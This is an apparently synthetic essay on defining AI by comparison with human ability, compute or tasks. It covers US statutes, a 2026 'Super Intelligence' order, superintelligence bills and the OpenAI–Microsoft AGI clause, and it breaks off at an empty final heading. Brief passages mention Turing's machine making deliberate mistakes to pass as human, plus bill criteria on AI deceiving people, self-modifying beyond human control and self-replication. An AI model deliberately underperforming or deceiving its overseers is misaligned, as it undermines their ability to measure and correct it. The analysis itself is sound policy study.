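# Defining AI by Human Ability, and How Such Definitions Age as Systems Improve

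## Three ways to define what an AI system can do

Laws, contracts, company safety policies and research scales often define artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with people. A contract's terms may depend on when a system outperforms humans at most paid work, and a safety policy may require extra safeguards once a model can do a junior researcher's job. These are human-referenced definitions, which specify a capability by comparing it with what people do. They are appealing because most readers have some idea of what a competent adult can do, while very few know what a score of 71 on a machine-learning test means.

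However, AI systems improve quickly, while the wording of a definition stays fixed. Almost every product on the market may meet a threshold that only two exceptional systems met a few years earlier. Duties, payments and safeguards depend on these definitions, so it matters how they age and whether other kinds age better. Lawmakers and companies also define AI systems in two other ways, by the amount of computation that went into a model or by the tasks a system must complete.

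### Where the human comparison came from

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. He thought that answering the question by looking at how people use the words would amount to taking an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typewritten messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. The test compares the interrogator's error rates in the two games, without requiring a definition of thinking. Turing expected that in about fifty years, a computer would play so well that the average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

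The field got its name five years later from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). The proposal began from the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. One of its aims was to make machines "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans". The word "now" ties this aim to its time, because fewer kinds of problems are reserved for humans each time machines learn to solve another.

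A better-known wording describes the goal as machine behaviour that "would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". It appears at the top of a mailing list appended to the 1955 proposal, although *John McCarthy* (Nilsson, 2012), a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, quotes it as part of the proposal itself. The list describes participation in the summer project in the past tense, so it was probably written afterwards.

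Marvin Minsky, one of the four proposers, offered a variant in 1968, describing AI as a science concerned with "making machines do things that would require intelligence if done by men". US legal definitions of AI still echo it. Rapaport (2022) notes in *Will AI Succeed?* that the two wordings differ slightly, since the earlier one concerns behaviour that observers would call intelligent, while Minsky's concerns things that really do require intelligence, at least in people. Both rely on the human case instead of explaining what intelligence is. This keeps them short, but it also leaves them open to challenge when people change their minds about which human activities need intelligence.

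### People, computation and tasks

A human-referenced definition such as "outperforms most skilled adults at reading chest X-rays" cannot be applied without a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test under stated conditions. The baseline depends heavily on those conditions. Radiologists with ten seconds per image will score very differently from radiologists with an hour and a reference library, and the phrase "most skilled adults" does not specify which conditions apply.

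A compute-based definition identifies a class of models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, such as "any model whose training used more than 10^25 FLOP". EU and US law have drawn lines of this kind. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers by a computer chip, and 10^25 of them is ten trillion trillion. Training takes place in stages. In pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. A compute-based definition relies on a link between the amount of computation and what the model can do, and applying it requires no comparison with people or test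 of the finished model.

A task-based definition requires success on stated tasks, whether or not people also take the test. An example is "finds and exploits an unknown flaw in a current web browser without help". Developers commonly check such abilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a method for marking the answers. A benchmark reaches saturation, and stops being useful, when the best systems score so near its ceiling that it can no longer tell better systems apart.

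In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) trace how quickly this has happened in mathematics. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems from 2021, lasted roughly three years before a language model passed 90%. The harder MATH set, also from 2021, lasted until December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 answered almost all of it correctly. Grok-3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American competition for strong school students, almost as soon as they came out.

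Definitions in use rarely belong to only one type. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon by the length of the tasks it can complete, but expresses that length in hours of human work. A regulator may use a FLOP count to decide which models to examine and a set of tasks to decide what to do about them. A mixed definition can fail because of any one of its parts, so it helps to know how each part can fail.

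### How a definition decays

A definition decays as it stops picking out what it was written to pick out. This happens in four ways, and a single invented rule can decay in all of them. Suppose a country requires companies to register any software that "translates better than 90% of licensed translators", so that inspectors can examine it before hospitals and courts come to rely on it. The regulator has 500 licensed translators translate the same 200 passages without software, and 90% of them score below 82 out of 100. Two of the forty products on sale score above 82, so the inspectors know which ones to examine.

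Five years later, thirty-eight of the forty products score above 82. Each entry in the register is correct, but the register now includes nearly every product on the market and doesn't distinguish a product that scores 83 from one that scores 99.

Benchmarks lose their value in the same way. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models a system's score as s = q + ξ + ε/B, where q is the system's true quality, ξ is any systematic bias in the test, ε is random noise and B is the validity of the benchmark. Halving B therefore quadruples the variance that comes from noise. B is a weighted sum over the test items, in which each item contributes φ(θ − c)(1 − z). Here θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the best current systems, φ is a curve that peaks where the two are equal, and z is a term explained below. An item far below the frontier adds almost nothing, and neither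 does one so hard that every system fails it. The argument is algebraic, and Esposito and Zhang have not fitted it to benchmark data, though they can point to cases such as SuperGLUE, a language-understanding test on which models exceeded the human score within eighteen months.

A threshold in a statute ages worse than a benchmark because it works like a test with a single item. Once c has passed the threshold, there are no harder items to measure further improvement.

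Suppose the regulator in the invented country measures the translators again, when most of them draft with software and correct the result. If they may use their ordinary tools in the test, the 90% mark rises from 82 to 94, and a product that scores 90 drops off the register though its code has not changed. If the regulator forbids the tools, translators who have lost the habit of working unaided may do worse than their predecessors, and the mark may fall to 78. The human reference also changes if the weakest translators leave for other work, because the same percentile then refers to a stronger group. The rule's wording is still "licensed translators" throughout, which doesn't make clear which group its authors meant or how they expected that group to work.

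The lawmakers wanted to find software that hospitals and courts would trust without a human check, and they used the test score as a proxy for that. In the first year it was a fair proxy. Then the 200 passages leaked onto the internet and into training data, and developers tuned their products to the graders' taste, until a product could score 95 and still confuse drug dosages in a hurried conversation on a ward. Esposito and Zhang's formula represents this kind of exposure as z, which runs from 0 to 1. An item with a z of 1 contributes nothing, however well its difficulty suits the systems under test. The score can also become a worse proxy without a leak. Hospitals may begin to depend on a mediocre product that scores 70, simply because it comes with their records system, and that dangerous product would then fall below the line.

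Finally, the parties rewrite the wording. Companies complain that every telephone app now needs a registration, so the ministry changes "90%" to "99%" and adds "without human review". This removes thirty-five of the thirty-eight products from the register. The change may count as a repair if the three that remain are the ones inspectors most need to see, but the companies with the most influence over the amendment may have chosen a figure just above what their own products achieve. Either way, the change affects anyone who relied on the old wording. A hospital whose supply contract refers to "registrable software" now has a different contract, though nobody renegotiated it.

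### The AI effect

People also move the bar informally, without rewriting a definition. This is the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a feat as a sign of intelligence once a machine manages it. Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck's account of early AI research, in which each new success, such as a program that played good checkers, met a chorus of critics who answered "but that's not thinking". The computer scientist Larry Tesler, in *CV*, a page about his own career, dates his version to about 1970: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". His remark was about how people regard themselves, but others usually misquote it as a definition of artificial intelligence.

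Garson's *As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore*, a posting to a mailing list on American English, collects variants of the joke from 1983 onwards, including "If it works, it isn't AI". Turing had already anticipated this reaction in 1950. He wrote that if someone describes the method by which a machine could do something, people will think the method "really rather base". He still expected educated opinion to change enough by the end of the century that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

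Krašovec offers a psychological explanation. People experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, so calling a machine intelligent seems to imply that it is aware. They are confident that it is not aware, and they resolve the conflict by denying that it is intelligent. Krašovec finds this pattern in critics who belittled AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, for lacking sentience. The explanation is plausible for critics who argue from sentience, but it is based on a reading of their texts, not on measurements of what people believe.

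It also leaves out a more respectable reason for changing one's mind. Rapaport notes that Goethe called chess a touchstone of human intelligence. A program that plays superb chess and can do nothing else is decent evidence that Goethe was wrong. If he was, critics who revise the standard have learned that skill at chess is a weaker proxy for general ability than they had supposed.

The AI effect and decay therefore produce opposite errors. The AI effect raises the bar after each success, so no system ever qualifies, while the most common form of decay leaves the bar fixed as systems improve, so nearly all of them eventually qualify. Vague definitions are vulnerable to both errors. A court that applies Minsky's phrase today has to decide which tasks "require intelligence", and if judges no longer think that translation does, the definition covers fewer systems even though nobody has amended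 it. A numerical threshold such as 82 out of 100 is harder to reinterpret in this way, but it becomes outdated more easily as systems improve.

### Durability, gaming and coverage

Three questions can be used to compare definitions as different as a contract clause and a count of arithmetic operations. One is about durability, which is how long a definition keeps identifying the right systems as AI improves. The figures for benchmarks range from about three years down to zero, and a statute or a long contract usually has to last longer than that.

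A definition is easy to game if someone can easily meet or avoid its wording without changing what the wording was meant to track. Companies have reason to push a score over the line to win a prize or payment, or to keep it under the line to escape a duty. In the translation example, a developer could sell a version with its performance held down to 81 and release the full version later as an update. Turing described a similar tactic. An interrogator might unmask the machine by its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic, and Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. One of his sample answers may be an example. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the player pauses for about thirty seconds and gives 105,621 instead of the correct sum, 105,721.

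Coverage is whether a definition includes the capabilities that matter, even those with no human counterpart. Turing raised this objection to his own imitation game. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and so fail the game. He called the objection "a very strong one" but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could be built to play well.

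That answer serves Turing's purpose, because he needed only a test that would provide good evidence when passed, but a safety rule based on it could make the serious mistake of excluding a dangerous system that fails the human comparison. For example, software that cannot hold a conversation might still be able to search ten thousand programs overnight for exploitable flaws. A rule about outperforming skilled adults in general would miss it. A compute-based rule would include it if its training used enough computation, though the number of operations doesn't indicate what the software can do. A task-based rule would include it only if somebody had listed that task.

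## US legal definitions of AI and the "Super Intelligence" order

Many statutes define AI in general so that agencies know which systems a programme, inventory or duty covers. Congress wrote an influential definition into section 238(g) of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, which became law in August 2018. The definition applied only to section 238, which covers the coordination of AI research at the Pentagon, but Congress reused it in later laws, including the AI in Government Act of 2020. It is still in force, and the White House budget office used it in its April 2025 instructions to federal agencies on using AI.

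The definition has five clauses, and a system qualifies if it satisfies any one of them. A system that satisfies none may also qualify, because the list begins with the word "includes".

### Section 238(g) on three systems

Three very different systems show what each clause does. The first is a spam filter that learns from the messages users report. The second is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind neural network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The third is a language-model agent, a current language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a browser and a command line to carry out jobs with many steps.

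| Clause of section 238(g) | Spam filter | AlphaFold 2 | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", or learns from data | Yes | Yes, by learning | Yes |
| Solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning and so on | Arguable | Probably not | Yes |
| Designed to "think or act like a human", including neural networks | Only if it is a neural network | Only as a neural network | Yes |
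| A set of techniques, including machine learning, that approximates a cognitive task | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| Designed to act rationally | Arguable | Probably not | Yes |

The spam filter easily satisfies the clause on oversight, since spammers change their wording every day and nobody checks each decision. AlphaFold 2 runs when a scientist submits a sequence, and the scientist then judges the result, so it qualifies only because it learned from known protein structures. The agent qualifies if it works alone, but if the developer makes a user approve every command, a lawyer could argue that the same model is now under significant oversight. The lawyer could also argue that the copy on sale no longer learns, because its training is over. The budget office ruled out the oversight argument in 2024, when it told agencies to count systems that operate with or without human oversight.

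The clause on human-like faculties is close to Minsky's 1968 formula, and the word "requiring" causes the same trouble. A person who sorts mail reads it and makes a judgement, but a simple filter can sort it by counting words, which suggests that the task never required human-like cognition. Read strictly, the clause builds in the AI effect, because a machine that succeeds by a non-human method is evidence that it shouldn't count as AI. The clause fits AlphaFold 2 poorly for a different reason. Nobody can look at a string of 300 amino acids and see how it folds, so there is no human performance for the program to resemble. Biologists used to find such structures through long laboratory work, such as firing X-rays at protein crystals.

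The next clause could bring AlphaFold 2 back under the definition because it includes the words "neural networks". But AlphaFold 2's designers were not trying to make it think or act like a person, and a court could decide that the clause covers neural networks only when their designers have that aim. If the court reads the clause more broadly, a spam filter built as a neural network counts under it and one that uses word frequencies doesn't, even if they block exactly the same messages.

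The clause on cognitive tasks covers techniques rather than finished systems. Sorting mail is a fair example of a cognitive task, but protein folding counts only if a task can be cognitive when no human mind performs it.

The rationality clause does not refer to humans. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook makes a similar distinction between systems that imitate people and systems that act rationally, meaning that they choose the action with the best expected result given what they know. A spam filter does this in a small way if it weighs the harm of losing a real message against the nuisance of an advertisement. AlphaFold 2 produces a protein structure but takes no action. The agent fits the clause fully, and would still fit if it planned in ways that no person has.

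All three systems therefore count as AI, but AlphaFold 2 qualifies mainly because the definition mentions learning and neural networks. A definition made only of the human comparisons would probably have missed it, even though its work earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The complete list covers AI systems well and will still apply to them as they improve. However, it has never distinguished an agent that can run a company's servers from a filter that hides advertisements.

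### Definitions without the human comparison

Congress took a different approach in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 according to the legal database CounselStack. Its definition, at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), covers machine-based systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Under the definition, these systems perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into a model by automated analysis, and use the model to formulate options. The definition mentions people only as the source of the objectives and does not require anything to resemble human thought.

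The wording came almost unchanged from a 2019 recommendation of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared. It replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives", added "content" to the list of outputs, and made inference the central requirement, so that an AI system now "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These changes suit language models, which write essays and acquire objectives in training that nobody stated. They also show that a definition can become outdated even if it doesn't mention human ability, since this one needed revision after four years. The US statute still has the older list of outputs. A lawyer could probably argue that an essay fits the list because it is a long series of predictions, but the drafters in 2019 were clearly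 thinking of other products.

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, closely follows the revised OECD text. It adds that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because the wording is "may", the definition also covers models that stop learning once they are on sale. Section 238(g) leaves open whether such models count.

All three functional definitions cover the spam filter, AlphaFold 2 and the agent, and a regulator can apply them without a human baseline or a debate about what human cognition is. But the definitions are broad. The main sentence of the US definition also covers a thermostat, which makes decisions that influence a real environment to reach a temperature the householder sets, and a spreadsheet that predicts next year's sales by extending last year's. The sentence about perception and models only partly solves this problem, since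 even a trend line is a simple model.

The OECD and EU texts use the verb "infers" to exclude ordinary software. Under a recital in the AI Act, the definition should not cover systems that only execute rules written by people, and the European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines also exclude basic data processing and simple forecasts from averages. The Act's definition therefore covers a filter that learned its list of blocked words from data, but not one that uses the same list written by hand. This test is much easier to apply than one based on human likeness, but it depends on how developers made the software and has little to do with how much harm it could cause.

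In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) makes the more radical objection that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. The name covers protein-structure prediction, chess programs, machine translation, face matching and language models, and Bender regards this grouping as part of the marketing because it suggests that a single technology can do all of these things. Removing the human comparison from the definition doesn't answer this objection, since the functional wording groups the same systems together.

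Legislators usually deal with the breadth by attaching duties to a narrower class. California's law on frontier models, for example, defines an AI model in nearly the same way as the OECD, according to the text CounselStack reproduces. But the law concentrates on "catastrophic risk", meaning a material contribution by a frontier model to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The EU adds rules for particular uses, such as sorting job applications, and separate rules for the largest general-purpose models. The broad definition can last a long time because it excludes so little, but the narrower categories have to determine which systems the duties cover.

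### The "Super Intelligence" order

Donald Trump's January 2025 order on AI policy used the definition of AI in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) (Federal Register, 2025). On 29 September 2026, Trump kept that definition but changed the term with Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the order applies to letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term.

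Trump justified the new name by telling the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and the White House argued in a fact sheet that the old name implies that the tools merely copy human thinking (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). In a poll on Trump's social network, 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence", though the only alternative was "superior intelligence". The administration also argued in the order itself that frontier systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence".

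AlphaFold 2 is good evidence for that last argument, since it does something no person can do. Critics of the industry also dislike the old name. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, published the day before Trump signed the order, complains that "artificial intelligence" implicitly makes human cognition the baseline for judging computation, which misdirects law and policy. But Sinha also considers "super intelligence" a misleading metaphor. It still compares machines with people, but places the machines above them.

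The order's definition is also broader than its reasons, which concern frontier systems. It covers every technology that US law already calls artificial intelligence, so a federal agency that buys a spam filter should now describe it as Super Intelligence in its reports. One of the pages that changed is NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), where the federal standards institute presents its work on AI. The page got its present title the day after the order.

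"Superintelligence" already had another meaning. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, calls it an existing term of art. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who uses it for AI that is "smarter than humans across the board". Bello argues that if every AI system is already superintelligent, the word can no longer mark the point beyond which more capable systems need closer checks. Representative Ted Lieu of California wants to reserve the term for that purpose. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that Lieu predicted Congress would use it only for a frontier language model that is near or past "the high bar of super intelligence".

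Bello's criticism is stronger for diplomacy than for legislation. The drafters of a statute can define a word however they like, and the order does not change existing statutes. Governments need a shared vocabulary to negotiate, and they are losing it. Washington has pressed its partners to adopt the new term, but Bello reports that an October statement by the chair of the International Monetary Fund's steering committee refers to "advanced intelligence technologies" instead. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, expects organisations to need two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some settings but not in all.

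Congress could still write the new name into law. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose legislation that defines Super Intelligence, which ended on 28 November according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). On 6 December, Giella still gave the borrowed definition as the current one. If Congress enacted that definition under the new name, a later law on superintelligence in Bengio's sense would need another term or would have to explain at length why it excludes devices such as thermostats.

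### Bills that regulate superintelligence

Congress already has bills that use the word in the higher sense. Exactly a year before Trump signed the order, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would create a programme at the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee that day, and Legisletter's tracking page lists no action since. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

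The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, three characteristics. It operates autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments. It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks. It has the potential to change or improve its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

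The bill's definition would be hard to apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic. According to Bello, METR estimated in May that an early version could complete software tasks that take a human expert about 17 hours, succeeding about half the time. The bill doesn't specify whether 17 hours is a long period, or whether a system that fails half the time is operating effectively. Results on software tasks with a clear end are also a poor guide to performance in open-ended environments.

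The comparison with people is harder still, because the bill specifies neither a group of people nor a list of domains. The model may well exceed a typical adult on most written examinations while falling short of the best specialist in each subject. Whether it exceeds people in "most" domains also depends on how the official divides up human thought. The model would do better on a list with ten branches of mathematics and one entry for childcare than on a list with the opposite proportions.

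One reader might consider the model capable of self-modification because it can write the kind of code that trains models, while another might require it to improve itself without help. Researchers have reached opposite answers even on the narrower question of whether models can replicate themselves. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai found that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by doing so, Bello writes, but Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and concluded that none had.

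Two officials could therefore read the definition in good faith and disagree about whether the same model meets it. Before anyone could apply it, the department would have to choose which people and tasks to use and what success rate to require. This ambiguity would have a limited effect in this bill, because the duty to take part in testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day, applies to systems above a training-compute threshold. The definition of superintelligence mainly affects what the department studies and which options it presents to Congress, possibly including nationalisation.

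In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose that nobody may develop or deploy a superintelligent system, so far more would depend on their definition. Their human comparison resembles Hawley and Blumenthal's, but it requires human-level performance only across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and it applies without the conditions on autonomy and self-modification. Current models can already program, translate and solve mathematical problems better than most adults, so a court that took typical adults as the baseline could find that the ban covers products already on sale. Casar evidently intends a narrower ban. In Roll Call's account of the bill's launch on 23 September, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), he says that it would not pause all AI systems.

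The bill also covers AI that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". This criterion avoids the question of which humans to compare AI with, and it would include dangerous systems that are unlike a person, but no laboratory can test it fully. The bill's list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" is more practical. Roll Call names three of them: deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Evaluators can at least set tasks for weapons design. Deception is a much weaker criterion, since a poker program deceives its opponents when it bluffs.

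Newer bills leave more of the judgement to a regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Under these, a new office in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. A regulator can revise its tests faster than Congress can amend a statute, although most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

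## The AGI clause in the OpenAI–Microsoft contract

Contracts can also depend on a comparison with people. From 2019, an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, limited some of Microsoft's rights to the period before OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). The companies published summaries of several versions but kept most of the terms secret. Much of what outsiders know comes from press reports and exhibits in a 2026 trial.

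### The Charter wording

The definition is older than the contract. OpenAI's Charter of 9 April 2018 described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and the phrase explained its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. A vague definition is enough for a mission statement, whose readers need only a general idea of the goal, but the parties to a contract must be able to decide whether the definition has been met on a particular day. Nearly every word of this one is open to argument.

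As in the superintelligence bills, "humans" could mean typical adults, the people who now do each job, or the best of them. "Outperform" could refer to quality alone or also to cost. If software drafts contracts slightly worse than a lawyer does but at a thousandth of the price, it may take most of the market without outperforming lawyers on quality. "Work" may or may not include physical jobs such as nursing and bricklaying, which a language model can't do without a robot. It also may or may not include valuable but unpaid work, such as caring for one's own children.

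Whether AI outperforms people at "most" work depends on how work is measured. Suppose AI outperforms people in six of a country's ten occupations, and those six account for 30% of working hours and 55% of wages. AI then outperforms people at most work when measured by occupations or wages, but not by hours.

Even OpenAI founders Brockman and Sutskever varied the wording, writing "automated systems" instead of "highly autonomous systems" in *The OpenAI Mission*. That is arguably a lower bar, since an automated system might still need a person to set up each job and check the result.

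The Charter also doesn't specify when to value the work, which matters more as AI improves. Suppose people in a small country earn $100 billion a year when two companies sign a contract. Ten years later, AI outperforms people at jobs that made up $60 billion of this. It does $50 billion worth of that work so cheaply that employers no longer pay people to do it. People still earn $50 billion from the other original jobs, and AI outperforms them at only $10 billion worth of these. The displaced workers may find new jobs that AI can't do, worth another $50 billion.

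| Work that counts | Total value | Value of work where AI is better | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work in the year of signing | $100 billion | $60 billion | 60% |
| Original jobs that people still do for pay | $50 billion | $10 billion | 20% |
| Those jobs plus the new ones | $100 billion | $10 billion | 10% |

The same system is AGI by the first count and far from it by the other two. In general, if AI outperforms people at *a*% of the original work and *d*% has dropped out of the paid economy, AI outperforms people at (*a* − *d*)/(100 − *d*) of the original work that remains. This fraction exceeds one half only when *a* is greater than 50 + *d*/2. If *d* is 50, for example, AI must outperform people at more than 75% of the original work. If employers automate every job as soon as AI is better at it, *d* always equals *a*, and the fraction stays at zero until no paid work is left.

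This is an economic version of the AI effect, because work stops counting once machines do it. The parties could avoid this by fixing the list of jobs when they sign. That would keep the test stable, but after twenty years it would measure AI against an economy that no longer exists.

### A licence for technology short of AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology.

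Brockman also used a different definition in the announcement, describing an AGI as a system that could master a field "to the world-expert level" and master more fields than any one person. This standard is much higher than the Charter's, since few workers are world experts, and it doesn't refer to the economy.

The contract used the Charter's definition of AGI, but in the singular. It became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes its definition as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter refers to "systems", so a collection of specialised programs might qualify together, whereas the contract's wording suggests that one system must meet the definition alone. Researchers have since proposed graded definitions of AGI, but the contract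 required a single answer on whether a system was AGI.

Heise's *General artificial intelligence*, citing the New York Times, reports that the clause was meant to stop Microsoft from misusing AGI. Accounts differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) reports that only OpenAI's board could declare AGI, after which Microsoft could keep using existing models but might lose access to later ones. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a harsher clause that would have cancelled all of Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology.

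On either account, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, because it could then sell its most valuable systems to anyone or withhold them. Microsoft stood to gain from a late declaration or none. But OpenAI had reasons to be careful about declaring AGI or threatening to, since it depended on Microsoft's money and data centres. Microsoft also had an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure, because it had contributed 85% of the limited partners' money, according to lawsuit documents reported by GeekWire.

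### The profit test

The companies reportedly added a financial test in 2023. They have never published it, and the details come from documents that the news site The Information described in December 2024. In the passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. There was a maximum because OpenAI capped its investors' returns at the time.

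Reports disagree on how the test worked. Heise reports that a model would count as AGI as soon as it generated $100 billion in profit. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* instead presents the profit as a requirement added to the Charter wording, so a system would have to meet both. A later article in The Decoder reports that OpenAI would not have to earn the money but would have to show that it could, using a method that Microsoft approved.

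A sum of money is more precise than "most economically valuable work", and it prevents OpenAI's board from declaring AGI whenever that suits OpenAI. But profit is a poor proxy for general ability. A company could earn $100 billion by selling advertisements next to a mediocre chatbot. It could also earn nothing from a system that outperforms every scientist, if competitors offer the same thing at cost or the system is too dangerous to sell. Testing for potential profit also requires forecasting prices and competition. If Microsoft, which has the most to lose from AGI, had to approve the forecasting method, it could delay a finding that AGI had been reached.

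The amount may not have been fixed either. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on its investment of about $13 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). California Insider adds that the target would rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025. Four increases of 20% would take it to about $191 billion by around 2029, when OpenAI expected its first annual profit. If the AGI test followed the investors' maximum return, the required amount would have more than doubled without any change in what people or machines can do.

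### The expert panel

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to become a more conventional company and needed Microsoft's approval. The Decoder reports that Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause, and that one compromise under discussion was to replace AGI with "artificial superintelligence", a later and equally disputed milestone.

The companies changed who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published on 28 October, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the exclusive right to host OpenAI's models for other companies' software,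 would last until AGI. OpenAI would also keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.

The 2030 date made the definition of AGI less important for Microsoft's access to research methods. A declaration in 2026 would have ended that access about four years early, but one in late 2030 would have made almost no difference. The published terms set no such end date for the revenue share, which The Decoder puts at 20%. If OpenAI took in $50 billion in a year, it would owe Microsoft $10 billion, and a verified AGI would end that obligation. Microsoft would recover about $2.7 billion of this in the value of its 27% stake in OpenAI, ignoring tax, but would be $7.3 billion worse off overall. OpenAI therefore still had a strong reason to declare AGI early.

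A panel is a reasonable answer to that problem, and experts can judge whether a system is generally capable without relying on its profits. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticizes the companies for not publishing the panel's members or criteria. Without criteria, the answer could depend on who sits on the panel. One group of economists might count only jobs that people still do, while another might use the economy of 2018. Under the published terms, the panel would act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it could reject a premature claim but couldn't identify an AGI that OpenAI preferred not to announce.

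OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. They said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it remained the same (OpenAI, 2026). The statement didn't include the definition, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the $100 billion test still applied, although OpenAI had by then replaced the capped returns on which the test was reportedly based.

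### The compute limit on Microsoft

The contract's earlier terms also barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI independently. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft also couldn't train models above a certain computing threshold, a limit that doesn't refer to human ability. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI unit, called this "a big limitation" for a company of its size.

The compute limit made the ban easier to enforce because Microsoft's engineers could calculate before training whether a model was allowed. If the contract had only prohibited work on AGI, Microsoft could have trained an enormous model and described it as an office assistant.

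The October 2025 agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. It kept compute thresholds only for cases where Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it. OpenAI described these thresholds as "significantly larger" than the systems used to train leading models at the time, without giving a figure. EU and US laws also use compute thresholds, but to decide which developers have safety duties. In the contract, the thresholds protected OpenAI's lead over a partner that had access to its methods. That protection would have weakened as developers learned to build better models with the same compute.

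### Why the clause ended

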